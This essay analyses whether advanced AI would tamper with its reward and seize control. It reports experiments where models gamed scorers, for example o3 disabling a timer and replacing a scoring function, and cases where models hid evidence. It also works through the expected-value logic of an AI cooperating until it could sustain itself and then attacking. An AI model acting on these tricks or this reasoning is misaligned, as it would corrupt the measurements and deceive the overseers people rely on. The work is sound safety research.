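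So far in the argument, the AI has only misled a camera. The fifth assumption is that an agent with enough ways to act could probably gain lasting control of its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent, such as humanity, in any winnable contest. The AI would want to defend the camera with energy that people would want to use to grow food. Even if it were 99.9999% sure of full reward for the next million years, it would still spend resources to become 99.99999% sure, perhaps by building defenses against comets. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as people losing the competition for energy and having none left to grow food.

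Cohen doesn't expect such an agent to reveal itself through small acts of tampering, because it would know that people would soon switch it off if it tampered before it was safe from them. He also doesn't think other AI systems could guard against it. If they too wanted reward, the more advanced agent could offer to secure theirs as well, and they would have no reason to refuse.

An agent of this kind would need little of the world's measuring infrastructure for its score. After the test with the paper, it has no use for the magic box, only for the camera and the wires. But it would still need accurate information about comets, power supplies and people who might interfere, so it would protect the many instruments that provide this information while corrupting the one that determines its score.

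The fourth assumption seems easier to dispute than Cohen allows. A test carries the risk that someone notices it, and people who know that an AI might hold paper in front of a camera can watch for that. In the cold store, a detection rate of 7.7% was enough to make constant tampering not worth the risk. But an AI that expects a million years of reward can accept a large risk for one useful test, and a brilliant one may find a test that nobody recognizes.

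Cohen accepts that designers could deliberately break some of the assumptions. An agent that maximized only its reward over the next hour would have little reason to run most tests and no time to take over the world, though it might have time to break the clock that ends the hour. Designers could also seal the agent and its operator in a room and have the agent maximize only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. The operator could then leave and report what the AI had said. A pessimistic agent, which assumes that anything new could turn out badly, would avoid radical actions. All these designs limit what the AI can do, so a company in a hurry might not choose them.

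### Do trained systems want reward?

A common objection, made by the AI researcher Alex Turner among others, is that an advanced AI wouldn't end up pursuing reward at all. A host of Hear This Idea put this to Cohen. Reward determines which habits of thought a system keeps during training, but the system may never think about reward. The host compared training to breeding dogs. If a breeder always picks the dog in each litter that does a task best, later dogs will be very good at the task, but none of them needs to know that anyone was selecting them. Evolution similarly selected people for having descendants, yet few people make that their main aim, and many use contraception.

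A system can also fully understand reward and choose not to pursue it. People avoid certain drugs that they know would feel wonderful, because addiction would make them neglect their families. An AI that valued keeping vaccines cold might leave the ice pack alone for a similar reason.

Cohen replies that to succeed on unfamiliar tasks, an agent must treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing. In a new video game, that observation is the score. The observation reaches the agent through a physical process, and the agent can interfere with that process. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to, and says it would take strong evidence to persuade him otherwise. He calls evolution slow and clumsy. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough for evolution to adapt people to them, whereas a training program can test an AI on imagined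 situations before any of them happen.

The reply establishes less than Cohen needs. Using an observation as evidence of a goal is different from having that observation as the goal. A cook tastes the soup to find out whether it needs salt, and would learn nothing by numbing the tongue. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent that uses the score only to decide what to do next wants the score to be informative. Cohen's best answer is his point about the box and the camera. The agent has to work out for itself what the score is evidence of, and "the score itself" is an explanation that always fits. In the design that learns the user's intention, the designers avoid this problem by supplying a rule that connects evidence to goal, which Cohen's agent lacks. So the disagreement is about whether training gives a system a firm enough view of what its score stands for. If it does, the third assumption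 fails.

Training might instill such a view more easily in some systems than in others. An AI that keeps learning from customers' ratings after its release has to interpret them every day, while one that stops learning and never sees another score has little use for theories about where scores come from. Today's language models also read about reward and grading before anyone trains them on tasks, so training can reinforce thoughts they already have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that an OpenAI model sided more with its grader over one training run, which makes it hard to dismiss Cohen's concern as merely theoretical.

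### From useful to inevitable

Other researchers besides Cohen and colleagues have argued that an AI is likely to seek control because control is useful. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes attempts to prove this mathematically. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

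In the cold store example, other values can change whether the AI tampers. Suppose the AI that values the display also counts deceiving the staff as a loss of 2 points. Tampering is now worth 7.5 points instead of 9.5, so the AI works honestly even if nobody ever inspects the store. With a loss of only 1 point, it would still tamper. A fixed aversion to deception also fails to prevent tampering if the gain is large enough. Cohen's agent stands to gain full reward for a million years, so its aversion would have to be enormous or absolute to stop it.

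One of the models Thorstad examines, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent takes resources from regions it cares little about and spends them where it cares more. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much the agent cares about each region, and could give a high value to the one where people live. In another model, Turner and colleagues show that agents would tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown under many different reward functions. Thorstad says this is far from showing that they would seize power over humanity. But if people monitor an AI, a tendency to avoid shutdown may be enough to give it a motive to hide bad readings.

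Thorstad doesn't discuss Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, and only some of his criticisms apply to them. He complains that theorems cited to support predictions of disaster often prove something weaker, but Cohen's argument does conclude that disaster would follow. His complaint about the "wise fool" applies better, because Cohen's agent is wise enough to outwit humanity yet cares only about a number from a camera. These traits can coexist, since an agent could understand exactly why people object to its plans and give their objections no weight. But someone has to show that training would produce an agent with such narrow values, and the six assumptions mostly concern how well the agent reasons.

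Even if an AI would benefit from controlling the world's instruments, it might not seize them. An AI that only wants accurate readings has little reason to, because it can usually buy them from sellers who are willing to keep supplying them. An AI that wants a false score or a false report has fewer honest options, since an honest inspector won't sell it one. The claim that an AI would seize instruments is therefore stronger for those that people use to judge it than for those that measure the weather.

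## What experiments show about AI systems that tamper with measurements

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly caught AI systems interfering with their own scores, nearly always on programming tasks, where software computes the score and a few lines of code can change it. Before that, researchers studied whether people could recognize tampering if an AI did it.

### Real and fake diamonds

In 2023, Roger and colleagues published benchmarks made up of four sets of text examples. In the simplest set, each example is a short program. A "vault" starts out holding a diamond. A protector and a robber each take some actions, and three commands then measure the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its description includes the word "Diamond". In a real success, the diamond is still in the vault at the end. In one fake success, the robber has taken the diamond, but the protector has left a rock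 that is just as hard and rewritten the code behind the other two measurements. All three measurements look right in both cases. The other sets use stories about an AI with a profit target, passages that a language model has rewritten, and functions that come with lists of tests. In the function set, a fake success is a wrong function that passes every test.

For each set, the researchers trained a language model to predict the readings and then tried to turn it into a detector of real successes, without giving it the true answers. The model had a "trusted set" of simple examples in which the researchers could rule out tampering, and an "untrusted set" in which some successes were fake but not labeled as fake. The vault data had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted examples, 40% were real successes and 10% were fake. A detector's score is the chance that it rates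 a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 50%.

One method exploits disagreement between readings. If the hardness looks right but the shine looks wrong, something odd has probably happened. The detector learns what the language model's internal activity looks like in such cases, then checks for the same pattern when all the readings agree. This worked best on the stories, but no detector there came close to a model trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simplest ones, although Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap as small in one place and large in another. On the functions, which most resemble a real problem for developers, the simplest methods beat the more complex ones, but none worked well, partly because the language model could barely predict the readings. On the same scale, it scored 77%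 for individual tests of the functions and 97% for individual readings of the vault.

The researchers built the tricks into these examples rather than an AI choosing to tamper, so the benchmarks aren't evidence about an AI's motives. They address how a manager with several favorable readings can decide whether to believe them. The detectors also needed cases that people understood well enough to trust, and a manager may run out of those once an AI does most of the work.

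### A program that took no time to run

By 2025, researchers could observe tampering without having to stage it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task that required OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer timed the program and compared its output with the correct answer. Graphics chips work in the background, so the timer has to wait for the chip to finish before it stops. o3 disabled this wait. Its program also searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program therefore appeared to compute the correct answer almost instantly.

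In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. Everitt and colleagues would call the timer trick input tampering, and replacing the scorer is close to what they call reward function tampering.

o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function, which may have suggested cheating and made it easier. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different, so METR couldn't isolate the cause.

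o3 often knew that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently thought its tricks were acceptable. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of METR's figures for one task: o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and in 95% when METR told it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR did 20 runs with each wording, so this is a difference between 16 and 19 and could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may not have believed the story.

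METR also paid people to get high scores on its tasks, and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. A few others started their clocks late, which is a simpler way to tamper with a timer.

This is good evidence that a model will corrupt a measurement to raise its score, but weaker evidence that it wants the score. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, and METR explains the cheating as a habit the model learned in training, where cheating did earn reward. There is also little sign that o3 tried to hide its cheating, since it described its tricks openly in its notes and comments. METR may have missed subtler cases. When it compared its two detection methods on an older Claude model, they found five cheating runs in total, but only two of the five were caught by both.

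### Siding with the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes "reward-hacking", which is unintended behavior that earns high reward, from "reward-seeking", in which a model works out what would earn high reward and acts on that. Either can occur without the other. A well-known game-playing program steered its boat in circles to collect points, which was reward-hacking even though the program had no concept of reward. A model that avoided tampering with a test only because it expected a grader to catch any cheating would be reward-seeking, even though it behaved exactly as its developers wanted.

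Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed their experiment to detect reward-seeking even in a well-behaved model. They train two copies of a model, each on about 9,000 invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learns that the automatic grader favors single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then write code for tasks that don't mention either preference. If each copy tends to use the marks it believes the grader favors, the model is following the grader.

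The two parties' wishes must conflict, because in an earlier version of the experiment, models that learned what one party wanted assumed that the others wanted it too. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

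They then applied it to four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that left out safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

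Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time if it had learned the opposite. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing had little effect. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it break the promise far less often, which suggests that a developer could mistake obedience to the grader for a commitment to keeping promises.

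The same pattern appeared in a task where the model would suffer consequences unless it falsified figures in reports to a regulator. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an AI corrupting data that an outside authority relies on.

These versions of o3 differ from the one OpenAI released. The experiment also can't distinguish an AI that values a high score from one that pleases its grader to avoid modification. The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of training. The effect did not appear. One person did this work during a course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in many ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained by reinforcement learning comes to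 favor its grader.

### Why more varied training might make this worse

Developers who find that a model has learned the wrong lesson often train it on a wider range of tasks. This could backfire by favoring a habit of working out what the grader rewards over tricks that suit only one task. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training. If all of them are at one task, training has 10,000 chances to improve a trick that suits only that task. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, training has only 100 chances to improve each such trick, but it can improve the habit on all 10,000 attempts.

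*Physics of RL* turns this intuition into a simple mathematical model. Thinking about the grader competes with task-specific skills, and whatever earns more reward becomes more common. Practice on one task also helps a little on similar ones. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still outcompete the task-specific skills if the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety it needed. The result assumes that thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average from the start, and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as the others do. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. A commenter points out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training should favor honest general skills too.

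Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, with the same amount of computing, varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers have checked the framework on several training setups. If the prediction holds for the largest models, a company that trains an AI on many kinds of work could end up with one that pays closer attention to how people measure it.

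### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads in these teams. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. An agent cheated if it got the faulty test to pass, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it expected. Most of this cheating games a measurement instead of altering it, though rewriting the test file also counted.

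Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Copying had an even larger effect. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected code cheated too. Every honest solution failed the test, so even a rejected cheat showed them a way to pass.

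A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat and a warning | 20% |
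| An accepted cheat and a warning | 82% |
| An accepted cheat and no warning | 94% |

(The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.)

The agents' response to the warnings suggests that passing was not their only goal. The cheat still worked after a warning, so an agent with only that goal should have ignored it, unless it took the warning as a sign that someone would check. Many agents wrote that the team's record showed the approach to be acceptable. This seems more like an employee following office habits than like Cohen's agent scheming to control a camera. It could still ruin a measuring system, because people often trust a reading when several sources agree on it, and agents that copy one another's shortcuts can agree and all be wrong.

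About four-fifths of the 20,111 agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Behavior also varied by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated reached 30% within a few rounds on one problem, while none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another.

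### Hiding the evidence

An AI that wanted to stop people from intervening would conceal its tampering, and there are a few reports of models hiding what they did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes METR's finding that an internal OpenAI model, instructed to use a particular piece of software, did the task another way and inserted code to erase the evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That resembles the cold-store AI with a hidden thermometer. But a model may hide a trick only to protect its score on that task, so neither case shows that the model feared replacement. METR's researchers saw no reason for alarm yet.

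Developers could accidentally make concealment more common by penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests repairing the scoring software instead of punishing the model. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confined what the model learned from each detected cheat to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This prevented even some kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

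### From test scores to physical instruments

Developers can no longer trust a score just because they told the AI not to interfere with it. If an AI can access the software that computes its score, the score needs an independent check. Good behavior in an experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this suspicion has already affected alignment test results.

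None of these experiments put an AI in charge of a network of physical sensors. o3 could read its scorer as text, try a trick and see within seconds whether it worked. To falsify a radiosonde's temperature readings in flight, an AI would need something to warm or cool the instrument, and data from satellites and neighboring stations might contradict the result. But once the signal reaches the ground, the sounding is a file, and an AI that processed it could alter it much as o3 altered the timer. The programming tests don't show whether current models would do so when the file is used to forecast tomorrow's weather and doesn't affect their score.

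The experiments were also short. Each agent worked on only a task or two, whereas an AI that took over the world's instruments would have to pursue a plan for months or years. Redwood Research describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score only on its current task, so it would gain nothing from controlling a sensor network next year. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such motives may not be stable. One copy of an AI could develop a more ambitious long-term goal while working and pass it to other copies through shared memory.

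Vaid's results provide a little evidence about how easily a bad habit persists. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect had disappeared. An AI with a long-term goal might write its notes more carefully so that its successor would share the goal.

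## Whether dependence would deter a takeover

An AI that passed a long-term goal from copy to copy might have reason to take power, but it would still need working equipment afterward. Chips wear out, power stations break down, and instruments need recalibrating. If only people can do this work, an AI that killed them would soon stop running. Some writers conclude that such an AI would leave people alone out of self-interest.

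### The argument in four premises

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone at once today would doom itself. It was replying to Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. The electricity grid would fail without its operators. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts only about five to seven years, and replacing it requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step relies on a few key companies in different countries, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

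The argument has four premises:

1. The AI has long-term goals, so it cares whether it survives.
2. To pursue those goals, it needs working instruments and industry.
3. Only willing people can supply them.
4. Attacking people would end the supply.

If all four are true, an attack would defeat its own purpose.

A clever AI might learn to do the work itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but argues that the AI couldn't be confident of success until it had tried. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and can't make chips. Trying the work before a takeover could also expose the AI. People may find it very hard to tell whether an AI is hiding its intentions, but they would probably notice if it started making semiconductors or running its own power grid.

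But the AI may not have to run these tests in secret. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their work as fast as they can, because it will save time and money. A company that replaces its calibration staff with robots is testing whether the AI can do without them, and will probably announce the result. These commercial tests would still be incomplete, because an automated laboratory that buys its enzymes from a company with human workers hasn't shown that it could operate alone. AI Impacts is therefore right that a test of the whole supply chain would be hard to hide, but each automated site would leave the AI with less to test.

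A commenter on the essay complains that it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions. For example, a small AI running on solar panels wouldn't need the grid. Panels can last for 30 years, and a few robots could collect spare chips from abandoned data centers while the AI slowly learned to make new ones. This would work only if the robots could keep one another running. It still weakens the second premise, because an AI that scales down its operations needs much less industry than one that maintains them.

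The first premise also has a gap. An AI that cared only about the next three years wouldn't worry about replacing chips that last for five. AI Impacts says that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but three years might be enough time to benefit from a takeover. AI Impacts also acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI might likewise attack even if it knew it wouldn't survive.

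### Willing people, informed people and working hands

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the third premise. They write in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* (If Anyone Builds It) that an AI could "piggyback" on human infrastructure until it had something better. It could take over existing industrial machines, use today's robots to build better robot factories, and order biological materials from laboratories that already make DNA. An AI therefore wouldn't have to build an industry from nothing. But most of those machines stop if their operators stay home, so the AI would need some way to keep people at work.

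An AI that depended on people for measurements could pay them. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the company's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups. One advertisement offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington (Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*), so agents are already trying to buy measurements. The company also collects data for AI and robotics firms and is helping to run an experimental laundromat with an AI as manager, according to its profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator.

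However, signing up does not guarantee work. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. JURIST adds that the agents usually act for a company or a developer, so a human employer is normally behind the AI. But someone can agree to count pigeons without knowing who wants the count or why.

An AI could also deceive people who already take measurements for a living. If it secretly controlled their managers' email, balloon crews could go on launching balloons and sending the same readings for months without learning that anything had changed. This would work only while the secret lasted, so an AI openly fighting humanity couldn't rely on it.

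An AI that used force wouldn't need willing workers. AI Impacts replies that it would have to enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills worldwide, which is much harder than controlling a small group. This reply is stronger the more people the AI needs. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a takeover might need only a few people, whom the AI could coerce or who would choose to help it.

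An AI could use cameras and earpieces to direct untrained people through manual work. Lee thinks this could become possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could be enough to fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee says it would take far more, probably millions at least, because the jobs are so spread out. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there needs help, and other people have to climb telephone poles or pull fiber-optic cable through crawl spaces. The same is true of weather balloons, because one person can't launch them from two stations at once.

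| How the AI gets the work done | Must the workers be willing? | Must they know whom they work for? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yes | No | Someone may trace the money |
| Deception | Yes, but under false beliefs | No | The secret may come out |
| Force | No | No, though many would guess | Workers may resist, flee or do the job badly |
| Cameras and earpieces | Only if the AI doesn't use force | No | It takes people in a great many places |

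The third premise is false as stated, because an AI could get human labor without informed consent, and sometimes without any consent. But the AI would still need a great many people to keep working, many of them skilled. A frightened technician can also do a job badly on purpose, and a false calibration would be much harder for an AI to spot than a missing truckload of ore.

### What self-sufficiency would take

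The third premise would fail completely if AI systems could do all this work themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra describes what they would have to do to keep copying themselves after all humans died. Their robots would first have to maintain the power supply and the data centers, and eventually run everything from quartz mines to chip factories. Later the AI systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, and use instruments to predict dangers such as solar storms so they could prepare for them.

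Under Cotra's definition, AI self-sufficiency depends on what AI systems already do as well as what they could do. An AI might be capable of running every power station through robots while people still do those jobs. If those people died suddenly, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the grid failed. People could therefore delay self-sufficiency by keeping some work for themselves, however capable AI became. Cotra doubts they would do so for long. She expects the AI industry to adopt the technology widely within a couple of years after it becomes good enough.

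In an essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the change into stages by asking what would happen to an industry's output if everyone in it stopped work. Farm output would fall by 100%, because tractors can't plow without people. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce something without people, however little. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess programs have already reached this stage, because a human partner only slows them down.

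Suppose a laboratory makes 100 measurements a day with people and AI working together. The stages might look like this:

| Stage | Measurements a day without people | Measurements a day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 20 |

People would lose much of their power to deter an attack long before they became useless. At adequacy, the laboratory would lose 95% of its output if its staff died. That would be a disaster for the AI, but it might survive, depending on how much measurement the laboratory needed for its own upkeep. If keeping the robots and instruments accurate took ten measurements a day, the five it could still make would not be enough, and the laboratory would gradually fail.

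Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. She expects research to reach them first, with adequacy within about two years of her essay, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. AI systems would then learn physical skills from much less data, and production would follow as companies built enough robots. She warns that people may not notice adequacy when it arrives, since companies don't give jobs to machines that can barely do them. The AI could also misjudge its own position. It might believe that it still needed people when it didn't, or believe that it no longer needed them when it did, and destroy itself along with them.

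### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about AI's physical capabilities. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doesn't expect there to be enough robots by then for it to control.

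Lee begins with the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, while a robot that dances well may still crush whatever it picks up. Cotra suspects that robots' main problem is their software. If so, better AI would make existing bodies much more useful, and manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, production has grown fast, but from tiny numbers, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Sales to those buyers are a poor guide to how many robots companies will want for ordinary work.

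A simple gripper can load a plastic plate into a reader, but replacing a delicate sensor or realigning a laser takes much finer control. Lee points out that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for clumsy robots. Manufacturers could also build instruments from large modules that a robot can swap. But these changes would be needed at thousands of sites, and the AI would have to wait for people to make them or make them itself.

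Lee also argues that robots are expensive to keep running. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

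Robots could also repair one another. If each robot breaks down after a week of work, a fleet of any size can sustain itself only if each repair takes less than a week of robot labor, including the labor of making spare parts. At one day per repair, the fleet would spend about a seventh of its working time on repairs. Lee's evidence is good because it comes from machines that companies have tried to run in the real world. But thin profits would matter much less to an AI that had already taken power and could run its robots at a loss.

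Their last disagreement is about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating chip production is so profitable. Cotra also argues that an AI might learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error.

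Trial and error is harder when the missing skill is calibration. Chip makers can tell a batch has failed because the chips don't work. An AI whose thermometers have all drifted in the same direction can't discover this by comparing them with one another. It would need a standard that doesn't drift, and nature provides some. Ice, liquid water and water vapor can exist together only at 0.01°C, and cesium atoms define the length of a second. An AI with capable robots could rebuild many standards this way. At Ginkgo's laboratory, it would have to make the reference samples that staff now prepare. Losing the experts would probably set an AI back a long time, but there is no clear reason the loss would be permanent.

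Lee and Cotra also suggest ways to tell whether AI is becoming less dependent on people. Lee regards the spread of humanoid robots as the best early sign, because he expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs and leave the rest to people. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI industry and track how many people it takes to sustain the AI systems. A fall in that number would be a concern even if the AI still couldn't do without people. If people are essential to only five of a supply chain's 500 steps, the AI has far fewer of them to bribe or threaten.

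### Attack now, later or never

Suppose an AI that cooperates can expect to secure 30 out of a possible 100, in units of whatever it values. An attempted takeover would succeed with probability 0.6, and failure would leave the AI with nothing. After winning, it would also have to keep itself running. Call the chance of this s, and assume that the AI gets 100 if it manages and nothing if it doesn't. An attack is then worth

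0.6 × s × 100 = 60s.

This is more than 30 only if s is greater than 0.5. An AI that was less than 50% sure of sustaining itself would do better to cooperate, even though it would probably win the fight.

The comparison is a version of the bargaining model of war, which Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to AI. In that model, one side prefers war only if its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of resources that survives the fighting, exceeds the share it already has. If the fighting in the example destroyed 20% of the prize, an attack would be worth 48s, and the AI would prefer to attack only if s were above 0.625.

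Now suppose that s is 0.3 today but will reach 0.9 in five years because companies are automating quickly. An attack today is worth 18, permanent cooperation is worth 30, and an attack in five years is worth 54. The AI should cooperate for five years and then attack. It should wait even if s is already 0.6, because an attack today would then be worth 36, which is more than permanent cooperation but less than an attack in five years. People who saw an AI cooperating could not tell whether it was loyal, permanently deterred or waiting for better robots.

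Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) leaves out the possibility that an AI could not sustain itself after a takeover. In the model, an AI earns one unit of reward in each period, values each period's reward 1% less than the one before, and faces a 1% chance per period that people shut it down. Cooperation is worth about 50 units and a takeover about 99, minus any reward lost by fighting. The AI should therefore attack unless fighting would lose it more than about 49 units. But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded 60% of the time and the AI lost nothing by fighting, the AI would need about an 85% chance of sustaining itself afterward for attacking to be the better choice. Saklakov also reasons that the AI should attack at once or not at all, because conditions in the model never change, but an AI that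 is becoming less dependent on people has a reason to wait.

The threshold of 0.5 also depends on how much the AI gets by cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that a misaligned AI may have very little to lose, because people would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its goals. If cooperation gave the AI in the example 3 instead of 30, it would gain from attacking whenever s was above 0.05, so dependence would hardly deter it.

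Forethought proposes paying AI systems for their work and training them to avoid risk. Suppose the AI values resources by their square root, so that 100 units are worth only about 1.8 times as much to it as 30. It would then attack only if s were above 0.91. In one of Forethought's examples, a very cautious AI prefers a 51% chance of receiving about $400 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Forethought only sketches how developers might train such an AI, and the plan fails if the AI is surer of winning than of being paid. Still, risk aversion would make dependence a stronger deterrent, because each doubt about robots or spare parts would do more to discourage an attack.

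### When waiting stops paying

An AI can't count on waiting five years if its developer may replace it before then. The table compares waiting five years, until s is 0.9, with attacking now, while s is 0.3, assuming that a replaced AI gets nothing.

| Chance of replacement each year | Chance of lasting five years | Value of waiting, then attacking | Value of attacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 54 | 18 |
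| 10% | 59% | 31.9 | 18 |
| 20% | 33% | 17.7 | 18 |
| 30% | 17% | 9.1 | 18 |

If the risk of replacement is 20% a year, attacking now is slightly better for the AI than waiting. It would attack even with only a 30% chance of sustaining itself, because cooperation no longer offers it a secure value of 30. The risk that another AI might take over first and leave it nothing can have the same effect, since it adds to the risk of replacement. Better human defenses could also lead the AI to attack sooner. If they would cut its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2 over the five years, waiting would be worth only 18 even with no risk of replacement.

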